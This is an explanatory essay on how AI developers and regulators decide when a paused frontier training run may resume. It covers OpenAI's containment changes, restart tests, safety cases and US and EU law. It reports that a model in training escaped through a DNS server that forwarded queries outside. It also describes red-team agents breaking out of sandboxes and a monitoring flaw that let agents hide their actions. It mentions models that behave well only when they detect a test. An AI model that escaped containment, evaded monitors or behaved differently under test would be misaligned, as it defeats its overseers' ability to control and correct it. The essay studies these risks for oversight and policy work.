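If a developer decides in advance what should trigger a pause but not what should end it, the pause will probably end when managers lose patience. Everyone in the company can see the cost of idle computers growing every day, but not an accident that a longer pause would have prevented. A restart test sets the conditions for resuming work before that pressure builds.

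OpenAI restarted twice in 2026, once job by job after the attack on Hugging Face and once on 1 October after the September escape. The October restart is worth studying closely because OpenAI later published a lot about what it had changed and tested.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). The models still have to learn to search and browse, so the company built an "offline world" of stored web pages, where agents keep their browsers and coding tools but can communicate only with authorised agents. OpenAI intends to keep this restriction until its safeguards are good enough to allow more access, but it has not specified what would be good enough.

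OpenAI's offline environment still has several outside connections for measuring performance, logging and checking identities, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI surrounds these connections with layers of isolation, including restricted virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer) and traffic filters.

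The September model had escaped through the domain name system (DNS), which translates domain names into numerical addresses. A DNS server inside the training environment was forwarding queries to the outside, and the model used those queries to ask a public chatbot questions. OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers and restricted lookups to approved addresses and record types.

OpenAI also widened its monitoring to all frontier RL runs and evaluations and to its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, detectors look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity, other models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can then read the full record and decide whether a person should step in.

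Monitoring worked fairly well in September, but the process for stopping the run did not. The system flagged the model within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. According to Diario TI, the automatic stop then failed, and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later. If the alert was top priority, the run continued about two hours longer than OpenAI's 30-minute rule from August allowed.

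Control Room, OpenAI's central stop control, no longer relies on each research job to stop itself. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every job receives an ID, and before producing output, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the ID is still authorised. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses all requests. The 35-second limit for stopping starts when someone gives the order, so it doesn't shorten the time people take to decide. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* noted that OpenAI had published no independent test results and no figures on how often it had used the control.

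OpenAI listed better shutdown systems among the improvements it made before restarting, but it did not announce Control Room until 9 November. It is unclear how much of Control Room was working on 1 October.

### How OpenAI tested the changes

OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of isolated copies of its research systems. It gave them code and configuration details, and their goals included reaching an outside server and crossing internal security boundaries. This was a demanding test because a model in ordinary training would usually know less about its surroundings and have less reason to escape.

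The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection, which gave them limited internet access. They also escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and communicated across barriers meant to separate them. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Its developers had fixed the cause in February without realising it was a security problem, but had not released a new version, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it found and reported the flaws in outside software to its maintainers.

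The Tribune quotes OpenAI as having found no internet route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". That finding doesn't rule out a difficult route that stayed hidden, or an easy route that the monitors could see. If the monitors could see the route, safety would still depend on someone stopping the run in time, which nobody did in September.

OpenAI tested its monitoring by replaying the recorded Hugging Face attack. The new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after studying that attack. The September detection is better evidence because nobody staged the incident, though it is only one case.

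A restart test also needs to specify how many failed attacks are enough. If *n* independent escape attempts all fail, testers can be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is below about 3 ÷ *n*. After 300 failures, the limit is 1%. At that rate, a training run of 100,000 tasks could still produce 1,000 escapes. To be equally confident that the expected number is below one, testers would need about 300,000 failed attempts.

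The real rate should be lower than this calculation suggests, because most training tasks don't ask the model to escape. But the attempts may not be independent, since 300,000 copies of one model may all overlook the same route. The model also improves during training, so a result from the first week may be out of date by the last week. OpenAI's guidelines recommend repeating these attacks with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during the training run.

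### What outsiders checked

Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI escorted the researchers on site and let them read internal code and documents and speak to some of its technical staff.

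METR's researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's internal monitors. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* adds that two settings could turn off monitoring for new agents, and that Codex agents could in principle take any action available to the person running them. The researchers also estimated that only 75% to 94% of internal traffic from agents at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring.

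OpenAI told the evaluators, METR and Redwood, that it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified those fixes when they published their findings on 22 October. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so their review could not show whether the changes made for the October restart worked. Some of the gaps may have closed sooner, because OpenAI was expanding the monitoring during the review.

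OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose on their own what it had removed. The evaluators expected later reviews to be more open.

Press reports of the restart mention no outside check of the new containment before 1 October. Most of the public evidence came afterwards:

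| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes guidelines for safety cases in RL training |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes RL training and internal use of its frontier models |
| 22 October | METR and Redwood publish their summary |
| 23 October | OpenAI discloses the restart and the results of its agents' attacks |
| 30 October | OpenAI describes its wider monitoring |
| 9 November | OpenAI announces Control Room |
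| 16 November | OpenAI signs agreements with four outside assessors |
| 18 November | OpenAI describes its safety reviews at each stage |

OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, 22 days after training resumed, too late for outsiders to object before the restart. It had a good reason to withhold details of a flaw until the maintainers could repair it, but it could still have published in September the results it would require before restarting.

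### The parts of a safety case

A developer can set out the evidence for a restart in a safety case, which must connect a claim to its evidence through an explicit argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recounts that British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965 and that other industries later adopted them.

For a training run, the claim might be that if the model reaches the live internet, staff will stop it within ten minutes. The evidence could include 300,000 failed attempts to escape from a copy of the network and a record of how quickly staff stopped test runs. To connect this evidence to the claim, the argument has to show that the copy matches the real network, that the attacking agents are at least as capable as the model in training, and that staff will respond as quickly at night as they did in the tests.

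Each of those points can also stop being true. The case no longer holds if the model becomes more capable than the agents that tested the network, if an engineer changes the network, or if someone discovers a new flaw. A careful developer would add an expiry date, because some changes go unnoticed. In September, for example, the DNS server was forwarding queries outside before the model exploited the gap, so any argument that the model could not reach the internet would already have been unsound.

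According to Raj, OpenAI requires every research job that runs agents to have an approved safety case. If OpenAI recorded which jobs relied on each case, it could withdraw authorisation from those jobs as soon as the case lapsed.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Three days before restarting, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models become more capable.

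The documents should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. A second team member then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the case and estimating the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language report, describes the approval that follows. The reviewers include the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

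This is a stronger check than the one in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, where an advisory group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject. A single reviewer can now stop a run that everyone else wants. But all three named reviewers are senior managers at the same company, and the research lead may also be responsible for the run under review. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would extend vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that people at one level of management don't hold them all.

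The leaders responsible for a run must answer for its safety case and incident response, including in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to delay a run they have doubts about, but it could also give them a reason to classify an incident as minor. thezvi wants an attempted breach to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up, which would make incidents harder to downplay.

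The affected run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, for example because the person on duty is asleep. This might not have helped in September, when someone started reviewing the alert within three minutes. The 30-minute rule from August covers that situation better because it requires staff to resolve the alert as well as acknowledge it.

The guidelines also call for a plan to pause every affected run if a new flaw could invalidate a safety case. Auditors should have enough access to check the case, and staff should keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output. For example, if that model graded another model's answers, stopping it would not undo its effect on the other model.

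OpenAI advises developers to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested and to set thresholds that block progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every alignment check before a restart and still misbehave afterwards.

OpenAI says it is already applying the guidelines and expects to revise them. Their effectiveness may still depend heavily on whether people feel able to use them. For example, a head of safety may never use a veto if they expect it to end their career. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned and argued that the industry had to look beyond rules to its culture.

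### Reviews after training

The September guidelines cover only RL training. In November, OpenAI described separate reviews for internal use and for release, which assess whether the model and its safeguards together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access.

A model can pass one review and fail the next without having changed, for example because the second review is for use outside its sandbox. OpenAI also assesses how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In its example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out.

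OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and that the Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, may oversee them. This wording doesn't commit OpenAI to having either body examine every decision. If a committee learns of a restart only after staff have approved it, the committee can correct the next decision, but the model will already be training.

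### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. In established industries, engineers begin a safety case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. Much of the AI research instead focuses on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not merely because test planes didn't crash.

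Feakins and colleagues also found that some of the research has gaps in its arguments. One framework places evidence directly beneath a claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument to connect them. A reader can't tell why a low score on a hacking test should mean that the model can't hack. Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, since a decision at one stage affects the risks at the next.

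Their larger worry is "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise in which people write a document to approve a decision they have already made. Safety cases have a good reputation from their use in other industries, but the authors argue that AI developers can't rely on it if they leave out the practices that earned it.

The research that Feakins and colleagues criticise offers a partial answer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counts training and fine-tuning as development. Another early framework noted that developers could adapt it for deciding whether to continue training. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge some of this but consider it underdeveloped.

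OpenAI's guidelines go further because they cover the data, the grading of answers and the training environment while the model is still learning. But they are limited to RL training, so they have the same problem of separation. A risk that starts in pretraining could be left out of both the pretraining and RL safety cases if each is written on the assumption that the other covers it.

Ryan Greenblatt objects more fundamentally that he thinks safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development, so his criticism applies to badly made ones. That is a fair defence of the method, but a team whose run depends on approval will still look harder for supporting evidence than for contrary evidence. A written dissent helps if its author has enough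 time and access to find something new.

Feakins and colleagues also oppose turning safety cases into rigid standards, because a good case adapts to its context. But a restart test needs some rigidity, or the developer can change the standard when waiting becomes expensive. The developer could fix the claim and the pass marks before the pause ends and let engineers choose how to meet them. If the engineers later found that a pass mark measured the wrong thing, they could change it with a published reason and the agreement of someone outside the training team.

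### Three kinds of restart test

A developer can end a pause when it has finished a list of tasks, when the evidence reaches a set standard, or when an outsider approves. Each of these criteria can let a dangerous project resume or hold up a safe one.

| Restart test | Dangers it can miss | How it can delay safe work |
|---|---|---|
| List of tasks done | A flaw that nobody listed, or a repair that doesn't work | A trivial task remains unfinished |
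| Standard of evidence met | An attack the testers didn't try, or a model that has outgrown the test | The standard requires more testing than the risk justifies |
| Outsider's approval | Something the developer didn't show, or changed after the visit | The assessor is slow or has no reason to accept any risk |

For its August restart, OpenAI required each paused job to meet a list of specified controls. The company also tested its environments but missed the DNS gap. In October it put much more effort into attacking its own defences, and its agents found flaws that nobody could have listed because nobody knew about them. OpenAI still judged for itself whether the results were good enough.

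METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring even though OpenAI's engineers knew the system far better. That supports having an outsider check the evidence before a restart. The assessor has to examine the current system, though, because an approval based on July's software would have meant little in October.

OpenAI engaged four assessors in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine claims about, for example, whether training encouraged the model to work against its developers. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. These terms are better than those METR and Redwood had in the summer, but thezvi thinks they still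 fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The terms Apollo describes cover access and publication. If restarting a project depended on outside approval, the assessor would also need the power to refuse it.

A developer could combine all three tests without making every pause very long. The task list would come first because it takes little effort to check. The developer would then have to meet a standard of evidence published at the start of the pause, and an assessor would repeat a sample of the tests on the system that will actually run the training. After September, the assessor should also test the stop control by setting off a realistic alert at night, without warning the staff on duty, and timing how long the model continues to produce output.

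## What can a regulator stop, and on what grounds?

An assessor's refusal stops a training run only if the developer has agreed to obey it or is legally required to. Under US nuclear law, a company with a combined licence to build and run a reactor can't operate the plant until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds that the plant meets the licence's acceptance criteria. AI regulators in Europe and the United States appear to have no comparable power over training, although several people proposed one in 2026.

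### The reactor that can't load fuel

The licence lists a plant's required inspections, tests and analyses, with the result that counts as a pass for each. The NRC approves the list before most of the construction. eCFR's *Operation under a combined license* gives the steps that follow:

1. At least 270 days before it plans to load fuel, the company tells the NRC the date. It updates the schedule every 30 days.
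2. At least 180 days before that date, the NRC publishes a notice. Anyone whose interests the plant may affect then has 60 days to request a hearing on whether it meets the criteria.
3. As far as possible, the NRC decides any objections within 180 days of the notice or by the planned loading date, whichever is later.
4. The company may not operate the plant until the NRC finds that it has met the criteria.

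The rule sets no date by which the NRC must allow a delayed plant to operate. A company that falls behind submits a new schedule and waits.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed Unit 3 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia in February 2012, and its owners first expected it to be running in 2016. The licence listed 398 items, and the operator reported on 29 July 2022 that the work on them was complete, according to POWER's *Vogtle 3 Gets NRC’s Approval to Begin Operation*. World Nuclear News' *Vogtle 3 approved to load fuel* (2022) reported that the NRC issued its finding on 3 August, which cleared the way to load fuel. Commercial operation began in July 2023, about seven years later than first expected.

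With 397 items accepted, the plant would have been 99.7% complete and still unable to load fuel, which is the 0/100 counting rule applied to a whole project. The final decision took only five days because the NRC had been reviewing the operator's submissions and inspecting the plant along the way. The gate therefore added very little to the project's delay of about seven years.

The company carries the burden of proof at the gate, but people who object to the plant must first make an initial case that it fails a criterion and that the failure would endanger the public. The NRC can grant them a hearing and still let the plant run in the meantime if it is satisfied that this would be safe enough. According to an NRC office instruction, the agency's staff recommended in 2013 that the commissioners delegate the final finding to the staff, which would leave it to engineers and inspectors. A newer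 set of licensing rules, also published by eCFR, keeps the same gate.

Two features of the nuclear rule would need to change for AI. One gate before fuel is loaded covers most of the danger from a reactor, because a reactor without fuel can't melt down. A model can break into other computers while it is still in training, so an AI developer would need to pass one gate before training and others afterwards. The NRC also knows what a reactor should do before anyone builds it, but a regulator writing a list of tests for the next frontier model would have to guess some of the abilities to test for.

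### What the European Commission can stop

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. These companies must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 it can require a company to comply with its obligations, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. It can also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

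The powers to restrict and withdraw a model apply to the European market. The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches that market, although a developer must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission can probably keep an unsafe model from European customers but not order a company to stop a training run in Texas. Keeping a model off the market also does little to protect its weights from theft when security work is late.

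The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also applies earlier, while a model is still being developed. It is voluntary, but the Commission treats it as a way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, with a margin for error. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must act before it proceeds, for example by adding safeguards or withholding the model.

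Signatories also have to estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier they have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions. If the Commission also had a forecast for the safeguard, it could compare the two and work out how likely the safeguard was to be ready before the model.

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a company decides for itself whether a risk is acceptable. It can also choose not to sign the code, as Meta did, but it must still meet the requirements of the EU AI Act. Missing a safety milestone breaches the Act only if it means the company fails to meet one of those requirements.

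### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models were trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

A developer therefore breaks Californian law by missing a safety milestone if it wrote the milestone into that framework as a commitment. Anthropic's roadmap goals probably don't count as commitments, since the company calls them public targets. A developer can change its framework without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes any material change within 30 days and gives its reasons. If in September it expects to miss an October deadline, it can move the deadline to January. It cannot legally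 claim to have met a deadline it missed, because SB 53 also bans materially false statements about compliance.

SB 53 doesn't give state officials the power to halt training or release. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks they see in using their models internally, so officials may learn that a model is dangerous without being able to stop it. The maximum penalty for one violation equals 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest developer covered by the main duties. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI concerned incidents that had already happened, not overdue safety work.

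New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced its main duties yet. The legislature's June 2025 version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text dropped that ban and follows California's approach, but it gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report incidents and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

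| Law | Does missing a self-set safety milestone break it? | Must the developer disclose the miss? | What can officials stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only if the developer also fails one of the Act's own duties | No general duty to publish it | Availability in the EU, with no express power over training |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if the published framework commits to it | It must publish material changes to the framework | Neither training nor release; the state can seek penalties |
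| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California | As in California | Neither training nor release; the state can seek penalties |

Illinois's SB 315 seems similar to the Californian and New York laws. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), groups the three laws as a source of common safeguards for other states to adopt. He asks separately for national and international rules on when development should slow or stop, which suggests he doesn't think the state laws already contain such rules. If SB 315 works like the Californian law, a missed milestone would matter in Illinois only when the developer had formally promised to meet it.

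### How Washington stopped two models in June

In 2026, the US government blocked access to frontier models using export controls, which were written for another purpose. The controls forced Anthropic to halt access to two of its models on 12 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

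Representative Ted Lieu found this an awkward use of export law. Mandiner's Hungarian report *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) says he was referring to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, whose hacking abilities had worried the Commerce Department. Export law governs who may receive a technology. It has no test for whether the developer has finished its safeguards, so the developer has no clear standard to meet before access resumes.

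Most of the federal plans that followed would give officials a power designed for this purpose. Lieu's July bill would create a formal procedure for responding to AI incidents, ranging from a slowdown to a complete shutdown. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models.

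In the House, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Their earlier draft, covered in June by Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), was milder. According to AI Central's *Free to Build*, it would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models but left them free to regulate how people use AI. An executive order from the same period as the draft asked developers for up to 30 days' early access to new models, but compliance was voluntary.

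Under the draft Anthropic circulated in October, only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. The judge would need to find an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would bar all other federal bodies from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use.

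| Proposal in 2026 | What the government could stop | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Deployment | The model is dangerous |
| Senate draft, September | Unsafe models | The model is unsafe |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | Superintelligence for good, and other advanced development for now | No case-by-case test |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Release or use, through a judge | Imminent catastrophe |
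| Amodei's principles, November | Release, internal use or training | Unacceptable risk, or safeguards that lag behind capability |

Late safety work is a sufficient reason to stop only in the last row. Under Anthropic's October draft, a developer could keep training while a year behind on weight security, because a late safeguard is rarely evidence of an imminent attack.

### What Amodei would let an agency block

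In his November essay, Amodei proposes two separate powers to stop work. Under the first, which is part of his principle on testing, government agencies or companies they license would test each frontier model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release if the risk to the public were unacceptable. He wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

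The second power is closer to a safety gate. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that a qualified agency would set capability thresholds and could block a model that crossed one without a matching improvement in safety and security. The agency might be CAISSI, the federal centre that tests AI models. Amodei suggests no values for the thresholds, and "matching improvement" would also need a definition. An agency could define it as a list of tests to pass at each threshold, much like Vogtle's 398 items.

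Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could make much longer. During that time, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, except for safety work. The wait is meant to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, Freedom Bunker reported.

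A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length because the developer still has its older model. Suppose the older model makes research twice as fast as people working alone, and the new one makes it three times as fast. In a 75-day wait, the developer does 150 days' worth of unaided research instead of 225. It then makes up the missing 75 days' worth in 25 days with the new model. More generally:

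Delay = waiting period × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)

The delay here is 75 × (1 − 2 ÷ 3) = 25 days. It would be longer if the new model were a bigger improvement, which is when more time would be most useful.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimated that the total effect of a 60- to 90-day wait would be to postpone full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait, if continued, would postpone these by about two and four weeks respectively. Under the same model, the company's six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

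These medians come from very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's rule would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could try to avoid it by improving its model in ten small steps instead of one large one. An agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed the wait.

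Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI thinks the waiting period is too short. He told TechCrunch that nothing in the proposals would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Lifland supports the waiting period but would make it longer.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay. It calls for limits on how far AI may surpass people, even if developers align it perfectly. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the limits could rise as confidence in the safeguards grew. For the first threshold, the developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

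This is a gate with the burden of proof on the developer, but the post doesn't name anyone who would enforce it. Altman and Brockman want the standards applied consistently, and accept that interpreting them will take some judgement.

They would base the thresholds on perplexity and other tests. Pachocki had made the case for perplexity a week earlier, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the company's scores on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithm is the usual natural one, each score converts into the average probability the model gives to the piece of text that actually comes next:

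Average probability = e^(−log-perplexity)

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Average probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

This average is a geometric mean, which falls sharply when a model is confidently wrong. Small gains on this scale have accompanied large gains in ability. Pachocki would require developers to reach a monitoring milestone before they passed the first limit. That milestone could be, for example, a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

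He acknowledges the measure's weaknesses. Companies use different test texts and train on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable, and OpenAI's scores come from predicting its own internal code. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular task people care about. Step-by-step reasoning also makes a model far more capable without changing its score. A developer could stay under the limit and still use reinforcement learning to train a much more dangerous model.

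Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because part of any text is impossible to predict. If it were 0.50, an improvement from 0.76 to 0.70 would close 23% of the remaining gap, but if it were 0.65, the same improvement would close 55%.

Developers now want a low score. A legal limit that could halt training over a low score would also give them a reason to report a higher one, perhaps by choosing text that is hard to predict. A regulator could prevent this by running the measurement itself, using the same secret text for every company.

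Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a METR employee who is unsure that it is the right basis for pacing but prefers it to counting computing power. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from getting more out of the same computers, which a count of computing power would miss. Perplexity seems useful as one of several tests that can each stop a model, but it would leave too much out if it were the only test.

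### Can a regulator tell when a model is too dangerous?

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, also of the AI Futures Project, argue that case-by-case regulation will fail because neither scientists nor officials can reliably judge what a model might do, and that companies would then "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Lifland and his colleagues would instead cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than judge a safety argument, but companies can do more with the same computing power every year, so the cap would have to keep falling.

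The United States is badly prepared for case-by-case decisions. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a tiny federal testing centre that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its staff reported to the White House, which raised doubts about their independence. The June House draft would have given the centre $100 million a year. The money would help it grow, but wouldn't make it independent of a president who wanted a particular model released.

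Before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves fuel loading at a plant, it checks results against criteria it set years earlier. It doesn't have to predict at that point everything that might go wrong. An AI agency could do the same for weight security, monitoring and stop controls, where a tester can observe a pass or a failure. It would still struggle to decide whether a model was hiding its intentions, because nobody has a test for that yet.

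Brivael Le Pogam, the start-up founder who attacked Amodei's essay, worries more about the officials' motives. He points out that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the people who would have the power to shut it down. Published tests, written reasons and a right of appeal would limit a bad official's power, but they would also slow down a good one, so a regulator would probably need to be able to order a short halt first and defend it afterwards.

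Lifland expects disputed decisions and "many huge problems" whichever process the law sets up. He still supports the power to block because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. His view seems right for severe risks, where the developer would otherwise probably approve its own work.

### Who would the rules favour?

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, accuses Anthropic of using safety law against its competitors. He says the company's lobbyists want to regulate every model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*. Leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. A start-up that adapted someone else's open model above the 10²⁵ threshold might have to meet the same requirements as Anthropic.

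It is fair to criticize the threshold, but raising it would answer the objection without giving up the power to halt projects. A law can also set a revenue threshold, as California's does, which exempts small companies regardless of which model they adapt. Amodei's essay proposes rules that would cover only frontier companies, and Lehane would regulate only a handful of well-funded laboratories.

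Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI makes nearly the opposite complaint. He agrees with much of the essay but notes that the only federal bill Anthropic has backed is its own October draft, which would have left regulators almost powerless over the company's training. Both critics could be right, since a law can impose heavy paperwork on small companies while requiring little of large ones. Amodei now promises to make passing his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests testing that promise by writing the strong bill the essay describes and publicly asking Anthropic whether it supports the bill.

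Such a bill might weaken state law. The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft would both override some state AI rules. If Congress did that without creating a real power to halt projects, developers would face less pressure than they do now. Amodei opposes this in his essay. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, he says he wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules.

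### What if China doesn't stop?

President Trump has argued that strict rules would slow American companies and let China catch up. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei's answer is to slow China as well. He would block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment, cut off remote access to data centres from China, and make it harder to steal or copy American models. The resulting lead would give American developers time to be careful.

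Amodei thinks leading American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would use up about two months of that lead by the time AI research was fully automated. The United States could probably lose that much time and stay ahead, especially if export controls worked. By the same reasoning, an open-ended halt would eventually use up the lead, and a threshold that requires solving an open alignment problem might produce such a halt.

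Lifland thinks the problem will take many years to solve, far longer than any American lead could allow. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. If China refused, he would resume research, but only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would also halt advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

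Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody has worked out what pacing AI would mean or how to enforce it, and that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if no better one is ready. The June export controls are an example of what a government can do in a hurry. They worked within hours on two models that customers were already using, but they did not restrict the developer's training runs.

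## Why are halting rules ignored, and how can one be written to hold?

A board or regulator may have a rule that calls for a halt and still let the project continue. One possible reason is *escalation of commitment*, the tendency to keep putting money or effort into a failing project. Psychologists have studied this for 50 years, mainly by asking people to make hypothetical business decisions. There is stronger evidence for the simpler explanation, that people dislike stopping when they are nearly finished, than for the best-known one, that they persist to defend their own earlier choices.

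### Defending an earlier choice

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play an executive at a company in financial trouble. Some chose which of two programmes would receive $10 million for product development, and the rest were told that somebody else had made that choice. All of them then saw several years of results and divided another $20 million between the two programmes. Students gave the most money to a failing programme when they had picked it themselves, although who had picked it had no bearing on its prospects.

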